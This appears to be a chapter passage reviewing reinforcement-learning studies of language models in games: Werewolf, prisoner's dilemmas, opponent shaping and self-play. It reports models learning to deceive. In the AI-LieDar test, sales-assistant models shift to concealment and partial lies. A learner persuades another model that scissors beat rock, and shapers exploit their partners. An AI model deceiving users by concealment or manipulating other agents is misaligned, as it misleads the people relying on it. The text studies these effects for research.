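| Hidden players' speeches that frame a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden players' speeches with a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

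In Werewolf, the villagers, who are the majority, learned to vote together. After 180 updates, the Seer announced its findings in 63% of its speeches, compared with 35% after imitation. Every villager voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, and the village won 36 of those. After imitation alone, this happened in 15 games, and the village won 9 of them. Voting together is sensible under the rules because the first vote often decides the game and the villagers can outvote the werewolves only if they agree.

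Copying was an easy way to agree. In one game, the Seer reported that a player was innocent and added that two others, Kathleen and Laura, were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers, including Shirley herself, repeated everything except the Seer's report word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Hidden players also copied their opponents' speeches, but to blend in. After 120 updates, 45% of their speeches were near copies of an opponent's, up from 2% after imitation training.

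A reward for winning doesn't measure how natural players sound, and Gemma-3-27B evidently didn't penalize the copying enough to prevent it. A judge model rated the players' believability at 6.5 out of 10 after imitation training and 5.5 after 120 updates. The score returned to 6.5 by update 240, as the copying declined. Human players would probably notice the copying quickly, but He and colleagues did not test the policy with people.

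### How deception changed

The hidden players came to make fewer statements they knew to be false, but they also framed players they knew to be innocent more often, so they did not become more honest. He et al. explain this by what other players can check. A false claim about a vote or a clue contradicts the record of the game, while "I find her suspicious" does not. During training, hidden players presumably lost more games when they made claims that others could refute.

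The decline in falsehoods does not include Undercover, where the hidden players must pretend to have the majority's word. After 180 updates, they described that word as their own in half of their speeches. The trend therefore applies to games in which a player can deceive without stating a false fact.

A similar change appeared outside the games, in AI-LieDar, a test in which the model plays an assistant with a reason to hide something, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations with each version of the model and used another model to judge the answers.

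| | Untrained | Imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Imitation made the model more truthful. Reinforcement learning on wins then replaced outright lies with partial ones, such as evasion and concealment, but did not significantly change the share of truthful answers. If a test counted only false statements, the model would wrongly appear to have become more honest during this second stage.

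## Rewards in repeated dilemmas: self-interest, cooperation and moral rules

Villagers in Werewolf win or lose together, so each has an interest in helping the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do badly if both defect. The table shows the usual points, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
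|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the iterated version, the same players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

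### When cooperation pays

Suppose the policy plays against tit-for-tat and the discount factor is $\gamma$. Steady cooperation earns 3 points every round. Steady defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 points every second round and nothing in between. Cooperation is at least as good as the two alternatives if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ge 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\iff\gamma\ge\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{3}{1-\gamma}\ge\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}\iff\gamma\ge\tfrac23$$

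With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten rounds, steady cooperation is worth 19.5 points and steady defection 10.5. But if players know which round is last, they can defect in it without being punished. Players who foresee this will also defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used ten-round games with these payoffs. Games of random length gave the same results, so the fixed ending probably doesn't explain the paper's findings.

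### Why independent learners drift to defection

Tit-for-tat punishes every defection, but an untrained opponent is usually less strict. Suppose the opponent always cooperates after cooperation but forgives some defections. A single defection gains 2 points at once and loses 3 points in the next round if the opponent retaliates. With $\gamma=0.9$, cooperation is the better choice only if the opponent punishes at least 74% of defections, so the policy learns to defect against more forgiving opponents.

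When both agents are learning, an agent that defects more often teaches its opponent to defect. The policy gradient omits the resulting loss of reward because it is computed only from games against the opponent's policy before the update. Each agent therefore learns as if its opponent were a fixed part of the environment, although the opponent will have changed by the next update.

Cooperation can therefore break down even after a good start. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), learners that began close to mutual cooperation started to cooperate less after a few hundred updates. But this decline isn't inevitable. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two simple learners can end up with high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on their learning rate and discount factor.

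Piche and colleagues tested whether language models, which often start out cooperative, would also drift towards mutual defection. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO in self-play and rewarded each player for its own points. The prompt called the moves A and B and didn't name the game. All the models initially scored more points than mutual defection gives, but they drifted towards it during training.

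The same thing happened in two games about dividing items, each also played over ten rounds:

- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players see all the values. They state their claims at the same time, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to them.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, the other at 1. Both send a message before making their claims, and the game reveals the hands afterwards.

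The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play in these games, then settled into playing greedily, while the Llama and Gemma models moved straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

In Trust-and-Split, if both players leave the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. A player who always claims everything from such a partner gets all ten coins with the winning hand and five with the losing one, which averages 52.5 points, a gain of only 2.5. If both players are greedy, each averages 27.5. Ordinary training rewards the immediate gain, so it leads both players to become greedy and score 22.5 points less than they would by cooperating.

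### Rewarding welfare or a moral rule

One remedy is to change the reward. An early attempt with language models, first released in 2024, came from Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on the dilemma with PPO, giving 4 points for a successful betrayal instead of 5. The opponent was tit-for-tat or a second learning model. The policy saw only the previous round and answered with a move alone, without reasoning. They compared four rewards:

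- the policy's own points;
- a "deontological" rule, which deducts 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated and gives 0 otherwise;
- a "utilitarian" reward, the sum of both players' points;
- the policy's own points combined with the rule.

The policy rewarded for its own points learned to defect even against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but in a long game against tit-for-tat, steady defection earns about 1 point a round and cooperation earns 3. The training software may explain the defection. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had to modify the same library for *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* because its standard version treats every response as a separate episode. If Tennant and colleagues used that version unchanged, training never counted the next round's punishment against a defection.

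The effects of the other rewards are easy to work out when training scores each move separately. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating adds 2 points whatever the other player does, so the policy should always cooperate. Under the combined reward, cooperating is better by 2 points after the other player has cooperated, and defecting is better by 1 point after the other player has defected, so the best policy is tit-for-tat. The rule by itself forbids betraying a cooperator but doesn't specify how to respond to a defector.

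When trained against tit-for-tat, the utilitarian policy learned mutual cooperation, and the policy trained on the rule almost never betrayed a cooperator. The combined reward also prevented betrayal, but policies trained with it cooperated only about half the time overall.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the policies on four other matrix games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that moved at random. The rule-trained policy still almost never defected after the opponent cooperated, and mostly defected after the opponent defected. The utilitarian policy cooperated in every game, including one in which mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise welfare.

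The rule's success in the new games is also weaker evidence than it seems. In all of them, "betrayal" meant choosing the second-named move after the opponent had chosen the first, so a model with a habit tied to the order of the names would score well. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original names, the models kept choosing the same names as before, which made the selfish model appear moral.

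In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) likewise object that the test games were too similar to the training game. They instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model on written moral dilemmas, and its choices on unseen dilemmas moved towards the intended utilitarian or deontological framework. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that training larger models with moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma also affected their choices in written scenarios, but the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a test of moral judgment fell from 78.0% to 66.5%.

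A reward for total welfare also leaves a policy open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained models on the sum of both players' points in Trust-and-Split. These models averaged 49.9 points when they played each other, almost the maximum. Against models each trained on its own points, they averaged 17.5 and their opponents averaged 50.6.

### Counting the other player's learning in the advantage

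Piche and colleagues' main method, Advantage Alignment, keeps each player's own points as the reward but changes the advantage. In round $t$, the policy (player 1) receives

$$C_t^1=A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

$A_t^1$ is the policy's ordinary advantage, its discounted points from round $t$ onward minus the average in other games with the same random draws. $A_t^2$ is the same quantity for the other player. The sum is over the policy's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most, so it is positive if the game has gone well for the policy so far. $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term, and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary GRPO.

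The extra term rewards reciprocity. Suppose the other player defects in round 1, giving the policy an advantage of −1, and the policy retaliates in round 2, giving the other player an advantage of −1 and itself −0.2. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the extra term is $0.5\cdot0.9\cdot(-1)\cdot(-0.9)=+0.405$. The total is +0.205, so training reinforces the retaliation even though it lost the policy points.

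Now suppose that round 1 went well for the policy, with an advantage of +1, and that it then betrays the other player for a gain of 0.2. The extra term becomes −0.405 and the total −0.205, so training discourages the betrayal even though it was profitable. The weight on the other side's gain was a fixed $\lambda$ in the trading games, but here its sign depends on the history of the game.

The method comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which tested it on small networks. It assumes that the other player favours moves in proportion to their rewards, so the policy can influence that player by changing those rewards. An older method, LOLA, calculates how the policy affects the other player's next update. The computation this requires grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules LOLA out for language models.

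*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that the extra term preserves Nash equilibria. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and training can still end there. Piche and colleagues found that, with a large $\beta$, a policy could increase the extra term by doing badly itself, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

#### Results against cooperative and greedy players

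The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B with eight random seeds. In half the training games, the opponent was an earlier version of the policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained policy cooperated with itself and with a player who always cooperates. Against a player who always defects, it lost only the first round and then defected too. The table shows points per round in the other two games, with the first player's points first.

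| First player | Second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

The policy did almost as well against a greedy player as another greedy player would. It earned much more than greedy players do when paired with a copy of itself, though less than the maximum. Two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy play, which lowered the averages. If those runs earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

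The failed runs may also explain why the policy seems to take advantage of cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the failed runs played like the greedy models, the other six runs averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44, so they did not exploit the cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 to 114, so the successful runs probably did exploit the cooperators somewhat in that game.

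A harder test is to train a new model to beat a fixed player. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, a 7-billion-parameter learner found ways to take more than its share in Trust-and-Split after about 50 updates. It sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins. Against the fixed Advantage Alignment policy, the learner found no way to take more than its share and learned to cooperate.

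Without the extra term, all three runs in each game became greedy, even with earlier versions as opponents, and the average in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two richer games. It isn't clear how well the method works with other models. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed output.

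### Shaping an opponent that learns

Opponent shaping means playing in a way that influences how another learner changes. Advantage Alignment does this through a formula. Garcia Segura and colleagues instead trained a policy on games in which the opponent visibly changes, a method they call ShapeLLM. Both players were Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters that answered with a single token. One round of training, called a trial, goes as follows:

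1. The shaper and an ordinary learner play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel copies.
2. The ordinary learner updates its weights to earn more in that episode. The shaper does not update.
3. They play four more episodes, and the learner updates after each. The shaper's prompt contains the last moves and a count of every outcome so far in the trial.
4. The shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all five episodes.

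A move that loses the shaper points in the first episode can therefore still benefit it overall if the move changes how the opponent plays in later episodes. The table gives average points per round after training. A betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma again earns 4 points.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
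| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

#### Exploiting a partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper almost always defected while its opponent kept cooperating. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight earns 3 points if the other swerves, but each loses 5 if they crash. The shaper soon stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve instead.

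The opponent's 0.10 points in the prisoner's dilemma are surprising, because it could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting. It had probably come to cooperate so consistently that it rarely defected, so its updates had few defections to reinforce. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, a player who chooses heads or tails at random can't lose on average, so an opponent that loses almost every round must be very predictable. The results show how far a shaper can exploit this particular learner, but a learner that explores more might avoid being exploited.

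The control experiment also leaves the cause of the advantage unclear. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and both still ended in mutual defection. But in the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper also had a learning rate a tenth of its opponent's, and the control did not reproduce that difference. A player that changes slowly forces a faster learner to adapt to it, so the difference in learning rates may explain some of the advantage.

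#### Steering a partner towards cooperation

In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 points each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer and earns 1 or 3 points. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper's self-interest was enough to produce cooperation because the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its partner.

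In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper returned its partner's cooperation only after the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The partner's payoff for each outcome stayed the same, but the partner's average score rose from 0.10 to 2.86 points a round. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper for both players' total points, it cooperated while its partner defected. Piche and colleagues' welfare-trained models had the same weakness.

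Two shapers might restrain each other, although Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied the question with simpler agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Agents that took their opponents' learning into account extorted ordinary learners, pushing them to cooperate on unfair terms. When two of these extorters trained against each other, they pushed each other into cooperating. Groups that contained only learning-aware agents from the start stayed in mutual defection, but groups that also included ordinary learners escaped it.

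In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed that small networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cooperate with each other if they also trained against a varied pool of opponents. The networks had to identify their opponent during a game and adapt, which let them influence each other. When the researchers removed the pool or told the networks who their opponent was, both sides defected.

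### Cooperating without being exploited

A good partner in a dilemma should cooperate with cooperators and resist exploitation by defectors. Ordinary training on a player's own points produces players that don't cooperate with cooperators, while training on total welfare produces players that defectors can exploit. The other methods compare as follows.

| Training | With a cooperative player | With a player who defects |
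|---|---|---|
| Rule against betrayal | almost never defects | mostly defects in return |
| Advantage Alignment | mostly cooperates, with some exploitation | loses little |
| Shaping for own points | takes nearly everything | not tested against a fixed defector |

The evidence for Advantage Alignment is stronger than that for the rule, because Piche and colleagues trained new models to exploit theirs, whereas the rule-trained model faced opponents that moved at random in the transfer tests. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets the further goal of inducing cooperation in a player who would otherwise defect. Advantage Alignment achieved this too, since the models trained to beat it became cooperative. Shapers can also induce cooperation, but in the prisoner's dilemma they exploited their partner's cooperation unless they had a bonus for cooperating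 in return.

The methods also need different information. Advantage Alignment uses the other player's rewards during training, which are available in self-play but usually not when the partner belongs to someone else. The rule needs only the partner's last move, but the designer must define betrayal in advance, which is easy when one of two moves is called defection. In Trust-and-Split, though, a rule against lying would not have been enough, because the greedy models reported their hands truthfully and still claimed every coin.

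## Whom the model trains against, and in what order

Weis and colleagues' networks learned to cooperate or defect depending on whom they trained against, so the choice of opponent can matter as much as the choice of reward. The other players can be a player that moves at random, a fixed program or language model, copies of the policy, earlier versions of it, or a pool of several kinds of player.

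### Learning to beat one opponent

A random player is easy to beat, so a weak policy quickly gets some wins to learn from, but a random player doesn't punish bad habits. Suppose the second player in Kuhn Poker ignores its card and makes every choice by tossing a coin. With the jack, betting then loses half a chip on average, while passing loses one. Betting is also better than passing with the queen, and just as good with the king, so betting with every card is an optimal policy against this opponent. A sensible second player would respond by calling with the king and queen and folding the jack. It would win a third of a chip per hand on average, six times what it would win at equilibrium.

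A more sensible fixed opponent has the same drawback. The best reply to the cautious second player from the first section is to bluff with every jack and fold every queen when facing a bet. If the policy also bets with every king, a second player who knows this strategy can respond as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | What happens | Chips for the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
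| King | Queen | a bet, called | −2 |
| King | Jack | a bet, not called | −1 |
| Queen | King | a pass, then a bet, not called | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | a pass, then a bluff, not called | +1 |
| Jack | King | a bluff, called | +2 |
| Jack | Queen | a bluff, called | +2 |

The second player wins half a chip per hand on average, compared with 1/18 at equilibrium. The policy's exploitability is therefore 4/9 of a chip, twice that of the player it learned to beat.

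An equilibrium player has no such weakness for the policy to exploit, but the policy can't learn how often to bluff by playing against it, as the poker section explained.

### Copies, earlier versions and pools

Self-play needs no outside opponent, and every game provides training data from every player's side. The opponent improves along with the policy, so a trick that beats only weak players soon stops working. However, the policy is learning to beat a player that keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time without getting any better.

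Training against earlier versions slows this cycle. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) saves copies of the policy during training and draws one, favoring recent copies, as the opponent for each full episode. The mix of opponents changes only gradually.

The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player makes the best reply to the average of past moves. If the past moves are one rock and one paper, the best reply is still paper, which wins once and draws once, while scissors wins once and loses once. Scissors becomes as good as paper only when paper has appeared twice as often as rock. The players still cycle through the moves, but each phase lasts longer than the one before, and the overall frequency of each move approaches one third.

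The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fictitious self-play as drawing the opponent with equal probability from all earlier versions of the policy. It also describes league training, which adds players trained only to find weaknesses. Some learn to beat the main policy and others to beat the whole collection of past players. A league can expose a flaw that no earlier version of the policy exploited, but it requires training several models at once.

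#### Why the theory favours zero-sum games

Suppose self-play in a two-player zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium worth $v$ to the policy. An opponent can lower the policy's payoff only by raising its own, and at equilibrium it can't do that by changing strategy. The policy therefore earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, including those it never trained against.

In a general-sum game, an opponent's mistake can hurt both players, as when a partner in the coin-splitting game claims too much and both get nothing. The guarantee also fails in zero-sum games with three or more independent players, because one opponent's mistake may benefit another opponent instead of the policy.

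Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium. In fictitious play, the average of all past play approaches an equilibrium, but ordinary self-play keeps only the latest policy. In *GARIP*'s Kuhn Poker results, which fit this, naive self-play ended up far more exploitable than fictitious play.

### Two-player games: the case for self-play

SPIRAL, by Liu and colleagues, compares self-play with training against fixed opponents. The policy trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won 0% of its games against that model at update 16, 37.5% at update 128 and 62.5% at update 384. The self-play policy's win rate against slightly earlier versions of itself stayed near 50%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy trained against Gemini was exploiting a static opponent, while the self-play policy kept learning.

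The win rates would also rise if the policy were playing better, so they don't support this conclusion on their own. The self-play policy's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose in much the same way, and the researchers count that rise as progress. Their reasoning tests are better evidence. The table shows averages over eight tests for a 4-billion-parameter model after training on Kuhn Poker.

| Opponent in training | Reasoning average |
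|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Copies of the policy | 43.4 |

The base model's prompts included worked examples and the trained models' prompts did not, so training against Gemini may have helped more than the table shows. This difference in prompts doesn't affect the ten-point gap between the Gemini-trained and self-play models, since neither saw examples. Training against a random player did even worse and ended in collapse.

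Yuan and colleagues also found that self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents. According to their slides, the fixed opponents were a tree-search program for tic-tac-toe and an equilibrium player for Kuhn Poker. The table gives scores on MARSHAL's scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the two seats where the scores differ by seat.

| Test game | Tic-tac-toe: self-play | Tic-tac-toe: against tree search | Kuhn Poker: self-play | Kuhn Poker: against equilibrium player |
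|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Kuhn Poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

The model trained against tree search played tic-tac-toe better, but the test opponents were also search programs, so familiarity with such opponents may have helped. It also did better at Kuhn Poker, about equally well at Leduc Hold'em, and much worse at the other three games. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, which fits the results for Connect Four and Hanabi but not for poker.

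The zeros in the last column probably have a different cause. Even a poor strategist would win an occasional game of tic-tac-toe or play a correct card in Hanabi. A score of exactly zero in five games suggests that the model stopped producing legal moves. MARSHAL's bonus for short answers may have contributed, because several moves earn the same number of chips against an equilibrium player, and among those moves the shorter answer gets the higher reward. The model's responses in the other games would show whether this happened. If it did, the run is weak evidence against training with fixed opponents in general.

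### A comparison in the card game Big 2

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested the same choice on small networks, with less variation between runs. The networks learned a four-player card game in which the first to get rid of all 13 cards wins. Each trained on 320,000 games against copies of its current policy, earlier versions of it, or a deterministic rule-based player. Patwa used both PPO and Monte Carlo Q, which estimates each move's value from the results of whole games. In the tests, one trained player faced three copies of an opponent, so a player of equal strength would win 25% of games.

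| Opponents in training | PPO against random players | PPO against rule-based players | Monte Carlo Q against rule-based players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the current policy | 90.1% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Earlier versions | 88.7% | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Rule-based player | 83.9% | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Self-play training gave the best results even against the rule-based player. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into the same few positions, so the policy explores too little. Earlier versions of the policy offer more variety, but the policy then spends part of its training on mistakes it can already exploit.

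The amount of training data may also explain the result. In self-play, the policy learns from all four seats, while against the rule-based player it learns from only one, so self-play provides roughly four times as many decisions from the same number of games. A fairer comparison would match the number of decisions. Each result also comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, so PPO's lead of 2.9 points over training against earlier versions could be due to chance.

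### Team games: the case for a fixed opponent

He and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in hidden-role games. They compared three ways of assigning the seats, each starting from the same imitation-trained model. The policy played one seat beside frozen teammates against Gemma-3-27B, every seat on one team against Gemma-3-27B, or every seat on both teams. The table shows win rates against Gemma-3-27B.

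| Training | Updates | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| One seat | 180 | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| One whole team | 120 | | 46.7% |
| One whole team | 180 | 80.3% | |
| Self-play | 40 | 68.6% | 42.8% |

Self-play collapsed near update 90. The model's responses ran on until they reached the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help. None of the twelve runs with a single trained seat collapsed.

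The evidence that training one seat generalises better is weaker. He and colleagues report the main run at the checkpoint that did best on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% after 60 updates but fell to 38.1% by update 180, slightly below the imitation-trained model. Ten further single-seat runs with half as many games per update averaged 45.2% at update 180. The whole-team result of 46.7% is well within the range of these single-seat results.

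Self-play's 42.8% was also measured much earlier in training. The ten lighter runs averaged 43.0% after 60 updates, so self-play may have generalised about as well until it collapsed. Its clear disadvantage in these experiments is instability.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. SPIRAL's clearest result is on reasoning tests, while MARSHAL's is on games with quite different rules. He and colleagues tested on new games of the same kind, against Gemma-3-27B, which two of their three policies had faced throughout training. The self-play policy had never played against it, so the test favoured the other two. Training against a fixed opponent can prepare a model well for new games against that opponent but help little elsewhere.

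The policies also started at different levels. He and colleagues' model won 57% of its training games before reinforcement learning began, while Liu and colleagues' policy was still winning none against Gemini at update 16. The win rate affects how much a policy can learn from methods such as GRPO, which compare the results of a group of games played from the same starting point. With eight games per group, a policy that wins 5% of the time loses all eight in about two thirds of groups, and those groups provide no information about which moves are better. Only about 1% of groups have eight identical results when the policy wins 57% of the time. Imitation training can therefore make a strong fixed opponent useful by raising the policy's initial win rate.

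An opponent's strength also matters in other ways. In *GIFT* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a 75% success rate at tic-tac-toe after training against Qwen3-14B, but only 46% after training against Gemini 2.5 Flash. *GIFT* attributes the difference to Qwen3-14B being the stronger opponent. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), where language models compete to solve mathematics problems, moving gradually to harder opponents gave 87.8% accuracy, while concentrating on very hard ones gave 86.1%. The gap is small but consistent with the idea that an opponent should be difficult and still beatable.

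The number of players probably explains why self-play was less stable in He and colleagues' games. Copies of the policy are only opponents in Kuhn Poker, but in a six-player game they are also teammates, who can develop private conventions like those of the silent crewmates in Among Us. Frozen teammates make such conventions harder to develop. But no study has used the same training method on both two-player and team games, so the effect of the number of players is hard to separate from the effects of the model or the algorithm.

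The results so far favour self-play in small two-player games and a beatable fixed opponent in team games, at least for a policy first trained by imitation. A more direct test would be to train the same imitation-trained model both ways and have each version play a third model that neither had played in training.

### Training a policy to adapt

If the policy will meet many kinds of opponent, a trainer can teach it to identify and exploit the one it is facing. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on sets of three games against the same opponent. They drew each opponent from a pool and did not tell the policy which one it was. The tic-tac-toe pool contained tree-search programs, players with a favourite pattern of moves, and players that move at random. The Kuhn Poker pool contained cautious, aggressive and intermediate players.

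After each game, the policy writes a short reflection on its mistakes and how to correct them. The next prompt includes these reflections, so the policy can change its strategy within a set while its weights stay the same. The reward for game $n$ is the improvement over the previous game:

$$\mathcal R_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0$$

A win is worth 10 points, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and each reward is the change from the previous result. If the policy loses, draws and then wins, its rewards are −10, +10 and +10. The intermediate results cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total is 10, the result of the last game. Losing the first game therefore doesn't lower the total if the policy learns something from it that helps it win the third.

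In practice the cancellation is only partial, because the method discounts later games by a factor of 0.6. Leaving aside a smaller discount within each game, the printed formula gives the moves in the first game a credit of $0.4x_1-0.12x_2+0.72x_3$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the results of the three games. The first result therefore still counts, but less than the last. Those moves get +3.2 if the model loses the first game, draws the second and wins the third, and −3.2 if it wins the first, draws the second and loses the third.

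Yang and colleagues group games by the kind of opponent and compare results within each group, much as role baselines compare games played from the same seat. Otherwise, a good result could just mean that the policy had met a weak player. With this grouping, the policy reached a success rate of 67.2% in tic-tac-toe against a tree-search program, compared with 54.7% when groups mixed opponents. GiGPO, a version of GRPO without the repeated games and reflections, reached 41.4%.

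#### How much the policy adapts

The results in Kuhn Poker provide little evidence about adaptation. The trained policy succeeded 65.6% of the time, but so did GiGPO, and an untrained model with a simple prompt reached 64.8%. These figures match fractions of 128 games, so the difference is a single game.

The study's main measure of success also makes adaptation look stronger. It is the probability of succeeding at least once in the first $k$ games, which rises with $k$ even if the player learns nothing. A player with a 31% chance of winning each game would win at least one of three games 67% of the time. The policy's draw rate against a stronger search program rose from 81.2% to 100%. If this rate is also the probability of at least one draw, a player that never adapted would reach 99.3% after three games. Separate success rates for each game would show how much the reflections help.

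The benefit of the pool itself also seems modest. A policy trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better than MAGE against the weaker search program, but against the stronger one, MAGE reached a 100% draw rate in fewer games. The mix of opponents also mattered, as success against the weaker program fell from 67.2% to 57.8% when players with favourite patterns made up more of the pool.

### Winning without modelling the opponent

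A policy can win by learning a simple habit that works against its opponent, without knowing what the opponent believes or plans. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested these abilities separately in a 50-round hide-and-seek game. In each round, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the opposite. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each move and, for some programs, what the opponent expected the model to do.

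Against an opponent that repeats its move after winning and switches after losing, one policy trained with GRPO averaged +38.3 points as seeker and +33.4 as hider, equivalent to winning 88% and 83% of rounds. The previous round completely determines this opponent's next move, so the policy needed only a simple rule to beat it. Against a program that models how the other player learns, the policy scored +1.0 as seeker and +0.5 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider.

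Random play breaks even on average, as in Matching Pennies, so GPT-5.4 must have predicted some of the policy's moves. But Xie and colleagues have no comparable results from before reinforcement learning, so the policy may already have been predictable then.

Imitation training showed the same gap between playing and predicting. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model's scores as both seeker and hider against the program that models learning. But when the model had to state the probability of the opponent's next move, its mean squared error was 0.131, higher than the 0.052 from always answering 50%. A model can win more often while its forecasts remain poor because it only needs to know which move is more likely, and forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice.

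Even GPT-5.4 was better at using the opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. When the researchers told it the opponent's true belief about its next move, the model made the best choice in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7% when it relied on its own estimate. In a separate test, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess.

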